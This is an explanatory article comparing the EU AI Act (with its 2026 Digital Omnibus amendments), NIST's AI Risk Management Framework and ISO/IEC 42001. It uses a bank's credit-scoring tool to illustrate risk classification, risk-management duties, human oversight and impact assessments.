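# AI governance frameworks compared: risk management, documentation and duties after release

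## What are the main AI governance frameworks, and whom does each one bind?

AI governance frameworks are the laws, guidelines and technical standards that set out how organisations should control the risks of the artificial intelligence they build or use. Three come up far more often than the rest. The EU AI Act is a European Union law. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and an organisation that meets it can obtain a certificate.

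The three frameworks set broadly similar duties. An organisation checks for possible harms repeatedly, not just once before launch. It keeps written evidence of what it found and did, and it stays responsible after the system goes into use. The frameworks differ in legal force. A company that sells a credit-scoring tool to European banks must comply with the AI Act, but NIST's framework is voluntary, and the company needs ISO/IEC 42001 certification only if a customer or its own board wants it.

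### Law, guidance and certifiable standards

A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they helped write it. Authorities can demand documents from a company, order its system off the market and fine it.

Voluntary guidance has no such enforcement system. NIST publishes a Playbook of suggested actions alongside its framework, says organisations can use as many or as few as suit their industry, and nobody audits the result. Guidance can still gain legal effect when a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it. Texas lawmakers did this in 2025. A company sued under the state's AI statute has a defence if it found the violation through its own internal review and otherwise substantially complied with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework.

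A certifiable standard falls between the two. Adopting it is voluntary, but it consists of requirements that an outside auditor can check, and an organisation that wants the certificate cannot choose only the easy ones. The pressure to comply comes from the market. For example, a bank may refuse to buy from a supplier without a certificate, as many companies already do for information security.

### Providers, deployers and the lifecycle

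Suppose a bank uses a scoring tool to help decide on consumer loans. A software company developed the tool and sells it under its own name. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system or model, or has another firm develop it, and supplies it under its own name. US laws usually use the term "developer". The bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. A person who uses a chatbot for private purposes is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act.

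The roles depend on what an organisation does, not what sort of company it is. A bank that builds its own scoring tool and puts it into use is both provider and deployer. NIST uses a looser term, "AI actors", taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The term covers anyone who plays an active part in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who operate the system.

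An AI system's lifecycle includes planning and design, data collection, model building and testing, release, everyday operation, and retirement. Older rules for manufactured goods concentrate on the moment of sale, while AI frameworks spread duties over the whole lifecycle, on the view that a test before release cannot establish how the system will behave a year later.

According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the data an AI system depends on can change, sometimes a lot and without warning, and the effect on its performance can be hard to understand. Failures are difficult to detect because both the systems and the settings in which they run are complex. Some of the risk comes from outside the technology and depends on who operates the system, what they use it for, which other AI systems it interacts with and the social setting.

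The scoring tool's provider, for example, trained the model on loans from years of low interest rates. When rates rise, households that used to repay comfortably begin to miss payments, so the data changes and a score that once indicated a safe borrower no longer does. The use changes when the bank starts setting credit limits for existing customers with the same score, a purpose for which nobody tested it. The model itself changes when the provider later ships a retrained version.

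Ordinary software also changes after release when its maker updates it, but a trained model is unusual because it can get worse even when nobody changes it. In its summary, NIST bases this point on how such systems work and gives no figure for how often it happens. The argument is strong enough to justify continued checks, but it is less help in deciding how often to check or how much money to spend on checking.

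### The EU AI Act and its roots in product safety

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose models. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

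The EU's AI Act is meant to make the European market for AI work better and encourage the use of trustworthy AI, while maintaining a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, explains that the law is needed because often no one can find out why a system reached a decision, so a person turned down for a job or a public benefit may be unable to tell whether the refusal was unfair. The Act bans a few practices outright, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems and leaves most other systems largely alone. The Commission's examples of high risk include credit scoring that denies someone the chance of a loan.

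Under the EU AI Act, providers have most of the duties, deployers have some, and importers and distributors have their own. The Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell there, and providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their systems.

Much of this design comes from European product-safety law. Since the 1980s the EU has regulated toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods in a similar way. The law sets the essential requirements, standards bodies supply the technical detail, the manufacturer shows before sale that the product conforms, and national authorities police the market afterwards. The AI Act keeps the method and most of the vocabulary, including "placing on the market", "conformity assessment" and "market surveillance".

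The AI Act is most closely tied to EU product safety law where AI is built into a physical product. Under one of the Act's two routes to high-risk status, an AI component is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deals with some of the resulting overlap. The Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people at least as well, so that manufacturers can drop the matching AI Act duties. The regulation also removes machinery from the Act's main regime entirely. The Commission will instead add corresponding AI requirements to the separate EU regulation on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

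The product model fits credit scoring less well. An engineer can trace an injury caused by a faulty brake to a part, but a biased credit score can lead lenders to refuse thousands of people a loan even when every component works as designed. The preamble to the Omnibus lists bias first among the risks specific to AI, ahead of unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack. A scoring tool therefore comes under the Act by the other route, a list of sensitive uses, rather than as part of a regulated product.

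### NIST, ISO and organisational risk management

The other two frameworks come from a different tradition, in which an organisation manages risk as part of running itself. The general reference is ISO 31000, a set of risk management guidelines published in 2009 and revised in 2018. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and the objectives are the organisation's own. A mining company, a hospital and a pension fund can all follow it, and each decides how much risk it will accept.

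NIST took its definition of risk management from ISO 31000 but changed the focus to include harm to individuals, groups, society and the environment as well as to the organisation. Its framework lets the people who run an organisation decide how much of that harm is acceptable. This is the biggest difference between organisational risk management and product-safety law, under which the legislator sets the requirements and a product that fails them may not be sold. A bank could follow NIST's guidance carefully and still accept an error rate that a regulator would reject.

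Congress ordered NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST (2021), a running record of the drafting, lists a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, two full drafts in 2022, and several workshops. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to the framework's introduction. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

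NIST's framework is for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, in any sector and at any size. The first part describes what makes a system trustworthy, and the second divides the work into four functions named govern, map, measure and manage. Because the framework has to suit organisations as different as a hospital and a games studio, it can't give either much detail about what to do day to day. This is partly why NIST also provides the Playbook and "profiles", which are versions of the framework for a particular technology or setting. The profile for generative AI came out in July 2024.

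ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Their joint committee wrote it for organisations of any size that provide or use AI systems. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and reviews by which an organisation runs an activity. It shares its structure with the ISO standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a company already certified to either will recognise most of the chapter headings. Independent certification bodies, rather than ISO, audit organisations and issue the certificates.

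In an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the auditor examines how the organisation runs its AI work and does not certify any single product as safe or fair. The provider of the scoring tool could therefore hold a valid certificate and still have a tool that fails the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A company could also make a sound tool but have procedures that would fail an audit.

### Principles that states share

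Two international texts, less detailed than these instruments, address governments. The OECD AI Principles, which date from May 2019 and were updated in 2024, set out five values for trustworthy AI: benefit to people and the planet; respect for human rights and fairness; transparency; robustness and safety; and accountability. They also make recommendations for national policy. The Principles are not legally binding, but in practice they have provided a common vocabulary. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD's, and the EU Act's definition is close to it, so lawyers in Washington and Brussels use the term to mean roughly the same thing.

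The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. States that ratify the convention undertake to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to have measures for identifying and reducing risks throughout an AI system's lifecycle. They must apply these obligations to public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf, but each state has a lot of freedom in how it addresses risks from the rest of the private sector. The convention affects a software company only through the measures its government takes to implement it.

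### What is in force in December 2026

EU law separates the day on which an act enters into force from the days on which its provisions begin to apply. The whole AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Its provisions apply in stages, and the Digital Omnibus moved the most important of them. The Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. With the changes included, the timetable runs as follows:

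- **2 February 2025:** the first eight bans, on practices such as social scoring, and a general duty on providers and deployers concerning their staff's understanding of AI.
- **2 August 2025:** the duties of providers of general-purpose models, and most of the provisions on governance and penalties.
- **2 August 2026:** most of the remaining rules, including those on transparency.
- **2 December 2026:** a ninth ban, on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Generators of synthetic content already on the market before August 2026 must also comply with the marking rules by this date.
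- **2 December 2027:** the duties for high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, among them credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028:** the duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The listed uses therefore gained sixteen months and the products gained a year. In the preamble, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to member states that had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. Civil-society groups opposed the postponement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service, gives August 2028 as the expected date for the law to take full effect.

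In December 2026, the bank and its supplier do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, the core of the Act, for the scoring tool. They do have to support AI literacy among their staff. The original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the Omnibus softened this to taking measures to develop it, without guaranteeing a result for any one employee. They must also avoid the banned practices. Data-protection and consumer-credit law apply to the tool in any case.

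Some scoring tools may stay outside the high-risk duties for much longer. Under the European Union's transitional rule, a system already on the market when those duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A system counts as on the market once its first unit is sold, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies in 2029 without new certification. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

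The exemption is hard to reconcile with the case for continuing duties, because the transitional rule exempts a model that stays the same while the economy changes around it, which is the situation NIST's argument about shifting data describes. How far the exemption extends will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. The recital that explains the rule gives no example, so a provider that retrains its model every quarter will have to decide whether retraining counts and be ready to defend that decision.

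The United States has no federal law corresponding to the AI Act, although some states now regulate developers of the most capable models. Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still current. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST reports that a revision is in progress, but no draft had appeared by early December 2026. Several websites wrongly announce a version 2.0. NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, offers version 1.0 for download and notes that a revision is under way.

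The extent of the revision is uncertain. Version 1.0 lists fairness, "with harmful biases managed", among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, and this may be the most important one for a credit-scoring tool. The Action Plan's list includes diversity, equity and inclusion but not bias, so NIST could leave the passage as it is or cut much of it. Updates to the NIST Playbook, which were supposed to come about twice a year, are on hold until the new framework is ready. NIST is still working on a further profile, and in April 2026 it published a concept note for operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and water.

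A change of name makes looking up these documents somewhat confusing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in their own language. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) explains that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The day after the order, NIST's topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new term as its title but listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies still wrote "AI".

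| Instrument | Addressee | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors, including many outside the EU | Binding law | Bans, general-purpose model duties and transparency rules apply; high-risk duties follow in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Voluntary guidance | Version 1.0 (January 2023) stands; revision in progress, no draft published |
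| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that provides or uses AI systems | Voluntary standard, open to certification | Available since December 2023 |
| OECD AI Principles | Governments, and AI actors in general | Non-binding | Adopted in 2019, updated in 2024 |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | States | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it | Open for signature since September 2024 |

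## How does each framework decide which systems need the most scrutiny?

The EU AI Act and NIST's framework define risk in much the same way, as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. They differ in who estimates it. EU legislators did so in advance for whole categories of use, so a system's class depends on the purpose its provider intends. NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 require each organisation to estimate the risk of each system in the setting where it is used.

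The two methods can give different answers for the same credit-scoring tool. Suppose the bank runs 100,000 loan applications a year through the tool it bought, 80,000 from people in group A and 20,000 from people in group B. The groups differ in a characteristic that discrimination law protects, such as ethnic origin.

### The EU test, step by step

The Act's test starts with whether the software is an AI system. To qualify, the software has to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, which excludes some automated decision tools. The bank's tool qualifies as an AI system because it learned to predict defaults from past loans.

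Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits some practices, and no amount of testing or documentation makes them lawful. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. The bans cover AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, exploits their age, disability or poverty, gives them a social score, or predicts crime from a person's profile alone. They also cover scraping facial images to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or school, and deducing traits such as race or religion from biometric data. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with a few exceptions such as searching for a kidnapped person.

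Of the banned practices, social scoring is the closest to what the bank's tool does. The ban covers rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A lending score based on income and repayment history should not meet that description, but the ban might cover a score that marked applicants down for the friends they have on social media.

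A provider can breach Article 5 despite good intentions. The ban on manipulation covers a system's effects as well as its objective. The newest ban, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material, prohibits a company from selling an image generator that lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material, even if the company never intended that use.

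If no ban applies, the provider checks whether the system is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, and whether the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Omnibus narrowed this test in July 2026. A component now has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a lift, for example, a system that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, while one that predicts which floor to wait at normally isn't. The European Union said in the preamble that the old definition was unclear and risked making more systems high-risk than their dangers justified.

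The credit-scoring tool is not part of a lift or a medical device, so its provider moves on to Annex III, the list of sensitive uses. The list has eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

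A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if Annex III lists its particular use. For example, Annex III lists pricing life or health insurance for individuals, but not pricing car insurance. Under essential services, it also lists evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

### Why the credit-scoring tool is high-risk

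According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III. A credit-scoring tool's measured error rate doesn't matter at this stage, so a tool that made almost no mistakes would still be covered. So would one whose every score a loan officer checked, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose. The guidelines are still a draft, although the Act required the Commission to provide them by February 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

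The provider defines the intended purpose, but it cannot do so with a disclaimer alone. Authorities look at the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation together. If a software company's terms of service rule out credit decisions but its brochure shows a bank approving loans, the European Commission would still treat the system as high-risk. It would also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the listed uses. If the provider does exclude them and a bank uses the system to score borrowers anyway, the bank can become responsible for the provider's duties.

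Small differences in purpose can put similar tools in different classes. The table gives the European Commission's draft view of several tools a bank might use.

| Purpose of the tool | High-risk under the credit-scoring entry? |
|---|---|
| Scoring individuals for consumer loans or mortgages | Yes |
| Scoring individuals and setting their interest rate in one process | Yes |
| Setting interest rates only, with a score from another system | No |
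| Mainly detecting fraud, such as forged income statements | No |
| Scoring applicants for travel or leisure loans only | No |
| Assessing companies from their financial statements | No |
| Monitoring the bank's exposure after it has lent the money | No |

Under the draft, the bank's tool would stay on the list if the bank also began using it to decide whether to raise existing customers' credit limits. A tool with several purposes is on the list if any one of them is listed, and the Commission counts a higher card limit or a longer credit line among the essential services.

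### The exemption and its limit

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned documents into structured data.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a draft.
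- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant rules.

The provider doesn't have to show separately that the remaining risk is small. The European Commission accepts that some risk may remain, but wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly. A program that sorts incoming loan applications by type could qualify for the exemption. It would probably lose the exemption if it also ranked the applications or marked some documents as more useful than others, because those judgements would affect the decision.

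Providers judge for themselves whether a system is exempt from the EU's high-risk rules. If they decide it is, they have to write down their reasons before release and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus simplified the registration duty but kept it. National authorities can ask for the written assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

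The credit-scoring tool cannot use the exemption under any of the four conditions, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour, and credit scoring does this. Splitting the tool into simple modules would not make it exempt, because the Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system.

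### The lower classes

Transparency duties under Article 50 may still apply to systems outside the high-risk class. For example, chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of image generators must mark the output as artificial. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones. The European Parliament's timeline describes everything below this level as minimal-risk and not regulated, although the general duty to support staff's AI literacy still applies. General-purpose models have their own rules, which depend partly on the computing power used in training.

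### How NIST and ISO assess risk in context

NIST's framework doesn't sort systems into classes, so an organisation has to work out how much scrutiny each one needs. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) describes how to do this through the framework's four functions. Most organisations start with the "map" function. They write down what the system is for, who will use it and where, and which laws and expectations apply. They then list the possible good and bad effects on people, organisations and society, and record how likely and how large each one is. The evidence can come from similar systems, public incident reports or people outside the development team.

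The organisation also documents its risk tolerance, the residual risk it will accept, and uses it to decide how much risk management the system needs. By the end of the mapping stage, it should know enough to decide whether to go ahead with the system. If it goes ahead, it measures the most significant risks first and records any that it can't or won't measure. NIST gives no formula for combining likelihood and magnitude and sets no threshold above which a risk is too high. Organisations may also fit their risk management to their resources, so a small lender and a large one could examine the same tool at very different depths.

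Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company first decides which of its activities its management system will cover and in what role, for instance as a provider or a customer of AI. A certificate for one division is little evidence about how the others manage AI, so a bank buying a scoring tool would need to check that the certificate covers the team that built it.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the three instruments, describes two kinds of assessment within that scope: a general risk assessment, and an impact assessment for systems that could seriously affect individuals, groups or society. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, explains the impact assessment in more detail. ISO/IEC 42001 does not itself define high risk, so the definition has to come from the context, a contract or, in the EU, the law.

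A contextual assessment could rate the bank's tool as high or modest risk, depending on the circumstances. Suppose the bank automatically refuses everyone with a low score, many people in group B have no other lender, and the provider trained the model on customers unlike them. A careful assessor would rate the risk high. The assessor would also test the tool separately on group B, because group A makes up four fifths of the applicants and would dominate any average. If instead the bank uses the score only for small loans, a loan officer reviews every refusal, and applicants can easily borrow elsewhere, the assessor might reasonably call the risk modest. The AI Act puts the tool in the high-risk class in both cases.

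### Do lists misjudge risk?

Critics of the AI Act, as Dhiman summarises them, object that a system's class depends mainly on whether its purpose is on a list, not on the measured probability and severity of harm. A system can therefore be high-risk in law while its measured risk is fairly low, or the other way round. Dhiman compares documents and gives no figures for how often this happens, so the paper is better evidence that such mismatches can occur than that they are common.

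The Commission's own examples illustrate the objection. A tool that only sets interest rates is outside the credit-scoring entry. If it consistently charged people in group B more, many of them could be unable to afford loans that the scoring tool had approved. But a small lender whose scoring tool worked equally well for both groups would still have to meet all the high-risk duties.

The main argument for a list is that it settles which systems need scrutiny before anyone has good data. When the software company first offers its tool for sale, nobody knows how often it will be wrong about this bank's applicants. The company is the most likely source of any estimate, and it saves money if the estimate is low. Under NIST's approach, an organisation that profits from a system also decides how closely to examine it. Under Annex III, the company can't avoid the rules by arguing that its tool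 is very accurate or that a person signs off on every result. The class is the same in every member state, so the company knows early in development which duties to plan for.

The list gives the most certainty in obvious cases such as consumer credit scoring. The European Commission's draft covers the listed uses in more than 140 pages, but providers will still have to work out, for instance, which loans count as leisure loans. Providers also define the intended purpose and apply the exemption themselves, so an argument about how dangerous a system is can become an argument about what it is for.

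The list can change as evidence of harm builds up. The Commission reviews it every year and can add a use whose risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. It has to consider, among other things, what harm the systems have caused, whether people can opt out and how reversible the outcome is. A contextual assessment would look at many of the same factors, but the Commission considers them for a whole category of systems and only after some delay. It can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and adding a ninth area would need new legislation.

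Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and evaluate that system's risks, so a listed system gets a contextual assessment too. If the list includes a fairly safe tool, the provider must do an analysis that may find little to fix. Leaving out a harmful tool is probably the worse mistake, because the Act then doesn't require anyone to do that analysis.

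## What does an AI risk management process consist of?

The EU AI Act, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 all describe risk management as a loop. An organisation works out what could go wrong with a system, estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be, acts to reduce the risk and checks how much remains. It repeats these steps for as long as the system is in use. The frameworks differ mainly in who has to do this and whose losses count as a risk. None of them sets a numerical limit on the remaining risk.

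### The steps in Article 9

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up a risk management system, document it, and keep reviewing and updating it over the AI system's whole lifecycle. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so a threat to the provider's profits doesn't count. In the current wording, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, the process has four steps:

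1. The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may arise from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. It evaluates other risks that come to light in monitoring data after release.
4. It adopts measures targeted at the risks it has identified.

The obvious risk of the credit-scoring tool is that it will refuse people who would have repaid their loans, and it might do this more often to people in group B than in group A. Foreseeable misuse means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. It doesn't have to be malicious. For example, a loan officer might type in a guess when an applicant has no payslip, or a branch might use a tool built for consumer loans to assess a shopkeeper's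 business loan.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or remove through development, design or adequate technical information. The software company can't stop employers from paying people in group B less because of discrimination, but it can check whether its model makes the disadvantage worse. For example, the model might treat a short credit history as a sign of unreliability when many people in group B have only recently arrived in the country.

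The Act also sets an order for the measures. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks they can't eliminate, they must add controls where appropriate. They must also give deployers the necessary information and, if appropriate, training. Safety engineers follow a similar order with machinery, preferring a guard over the blade to a warning label. The provider of the scoring tool should therefore try retraining the model on better data about group B before it adds a rule that sends borderline refusals to a loan officer, and it shouldn't rely on a warning in the manual for a fault it could have fixed. It must also consider how much the bank's staff are likely to know, and whether the tool is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

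An earlier draft, reproduced in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023), required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible". The final text replaces this with "technically feasible", which is a little narrower. Neither phrase mentions cost, so a provider can't simply argue that a fix is expensive, although it has some room to do so because the duty covers only risks it can "reasonably" reduce. The draft also required providers to tell users about the remaining risks. Article 9 no longer contains that sentence, but the instructions for use must still describe known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may put people's health, safety or rights at risk.

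Providers must test the system before release, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. If they chose the metric after seeing the results, they could pick one that the system happened to pass. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but a sensible one would allow for chance. If a provider tests its tool on 100 creditworthy people from group B and the tool refuses 12 of them, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. If it refuses 120 out of 1,000, the range narrows to about 10% to 14%. The tool would pass a 15% threshold in both tests, but in the smaller one it could have passed by luck.

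The last requirement is that the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards, must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, since several small risks can add up to a large one. The Act does not specify who decides what is acceptable. A draft European standard on Article 9, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), assigns that decision to the provider. CEN and CENELEC are the European standards bodies that the Commission asked to supply the technical detail.

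The draft standard would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, with one process for individual risks and another for the overall risk. An annex covers how to set these criteria for interference with fundamental rights, which is harder to measure than injury. But CEN-CENELEC explicitly do not specify what levels of risk are acceptable. The text could still change. The public enquiry in Germany ends on 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the entry for the draft by the German standards body DIN.

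### Human oversight as a safeguard

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Riskier or more autonomous systems need stronger measures.

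The software company might, for example, show the loan officer the main reasons for each score and include a button for overriding a refusal. The bank then has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who needs a manager's signature for every override doesn't have much authority in practice.

A known weakness of human oversight is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act names this problem and requires providers to supply the system in a way that helps overseers stay aware of it. Awareness is probably not enough. A loan officer with a long queue has little time to reconsider each case. An officer who overrides a refusal can be blamed if the borrower defaults. If the officer agrees with a wrong refusal, the bank will probably never find out, because the applicant doesn't get the chance to repay.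 The officer therefore has reasons to agree with the tool even after good training.

For remote biometric identification, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for credit scoring, but a bank could still make its reviews more independent by having officers record their own opinion before they see the score. It could also mix in applications that the tool is known to have wrongly refused and count how many the officers catch. The number of overrides is a poor measure on its own, because a low number could mean the tool is very good or nobody is really checking.

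Oversight is more useful for some risks than others. An officer can notice that the tool has misread an income of €30,000 as €3,000, but can't easily see that it refuses creditworthy people in group B too often, because that pattern only appears across thousands of applications.

### The bank's fundamental rights impact assessment

The provider's process covers the tool in general, but the provider may know little about a particular bank's customers. Article 27 therefore requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) lists these deployers as public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that assess creditworthiness or risks for life and health insurance. Systems listed under critical infrastructure are exempt.

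The bank has this duty because it uses a credit-scoring tool, even though it's a private company. A private manufacturer that uses a high-risk hiring tool normally doesn't have to do the assessment, although a bad hiring decision can be just as serious for the applicant.

The assessment has to describe:

- how the bank will use the tool in its lending process
- for how long and how often it will use the tool
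- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how human oversight will work
- what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The bank's assessment would include both groups A and B. The bank should explain, for instance, that many people in group B can't easily borrow elsewhere, and that it will let them ask for a fresh decision from someone who hasn't seen the score. It can use an earlier assessment of a similar case or one the provider has done, but it has to update anything that is out of date. After the Digital Omnibus changes, it can also refer to relevant parts of its data-protection impact assessment instead of repeating them.

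The bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27 doesn't require the authority's approval, and unlike Article 9 it doesn't require anyone to judge the remaining risk acceptable. The bank could therefore describe a serious risk to group B accurately, set up a complaints desk and begin using the tool. Other laws, including those against discrimination, might still stop the bank from using it.

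### NIST's four functions

NIST's framework covers similar activities under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function has numbered subcategories that describe outcomes rather than give instructions. NIST doesn't intend the subcategories as a checklist, and organisations can choose which ones to use.

**Govern** applies to all the other work. It covers policies, training and responsibilities, including senior executives' responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3). An organisation also sets up a process for deciding how much risk management each system needs, based on the organisation's risk tolerance (Govern 1.3).

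**Map** covers the system's purpose and context, including the organisation's risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and the likelihood and size of each possible effect (Map 5.1). These effects include benefits. For the scoring tool, the benefits might be faster decisions and more loans to people a loan officer would have turned down.

In **Measure**, the organisation gathers evidence about the risks, starting with the most significant (Measure 1.1). It evaluates fairness and bias (Measure 2.11). It also has to show that the system is safe, that the residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance and that the system can fail safely (Measure 2.6). A loan-scoring tool could fail safely by passing an application to a loan officer, without a score, when the applicant is unlike anyone in the training data. People who didn't develop the system should take part in the assessments (Measure 1.3).

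**Manage** is where the organisation acts on the results. Its first category has four parts:

- Manage 1.1: decide whether the system achieves its purpose and whether to go ahead with it.
- Manage 1.2: rank the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available to deal with them.
- Manage 1.3: plan a response to each high-priority risk, which could mean mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it.
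- Manage 1.4: document the remaining risks to organisations that acquire the system and to its end users.

The first of these can end the project. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's chapter on this function, points out that AI may not be the right solution to a problem and recommends formally weighing the risks against the benefits. The bank might find that a simple scorecard, which assigns fixed points to a few facts about the applicant, is nearly as accurate and much easier to check.

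The option of transferring a risk shows how much NIST's approach draws on ordinary business risk management. The software company could reduce its own risk by buying insurance against discrimination claims, but the applicants in group B would still receive the same refusals. Article 9 of the AI Act doesn't offer transfer as an option because it covers the risk to the applicants, which insurance doesn't reduce.

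Under Map 1.5 and Measure 2.6, the organisation sets its own risk tolerances and then checks whether the system stays within them. NIST says these tolerances can come from sources such as industry practice, the organisation's values and the law. It recommends following any existing rules for the sector. If there aren't any, the organisation has to develop its own.

### Risk and impact in ISO/IEC 42001

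ISO/IEC 42001 uses a cycle called plan-do-check-act, which is common to ISO's management standards. An organisation plans how to deal with risks (mainly in clause 6), carries out the plan (clause 8), checks the results through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews (clause 9), and corrects what went wrong (clause 10) before starting again.

The planning clause contains three tasks, according to Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a consultancy's guide to the standard. In risk assessment (clause 6.1.2), the organisation uses a consistent method to determine what could go wrong, how likely and serious it is, and which risks need action. In risk treatment (6.1.3), it chooses controls and gets management to approve its plan for the significant risks. In impact assessment (6.1.4), it examines how the system could affect people and society, including through misuse, and uses the findings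 to improve its risk management.

During treatment, the organisation must compare its controls with a reference list in the standard's Annex A. Dhiman counts 38 controls in the list, grouped under nine objectives. The comparison helps the organisation notice controls it has missed, such as one on data quality. Clause 8 then requires the organisation to carry out the assessments and the treatment as part of its operations.

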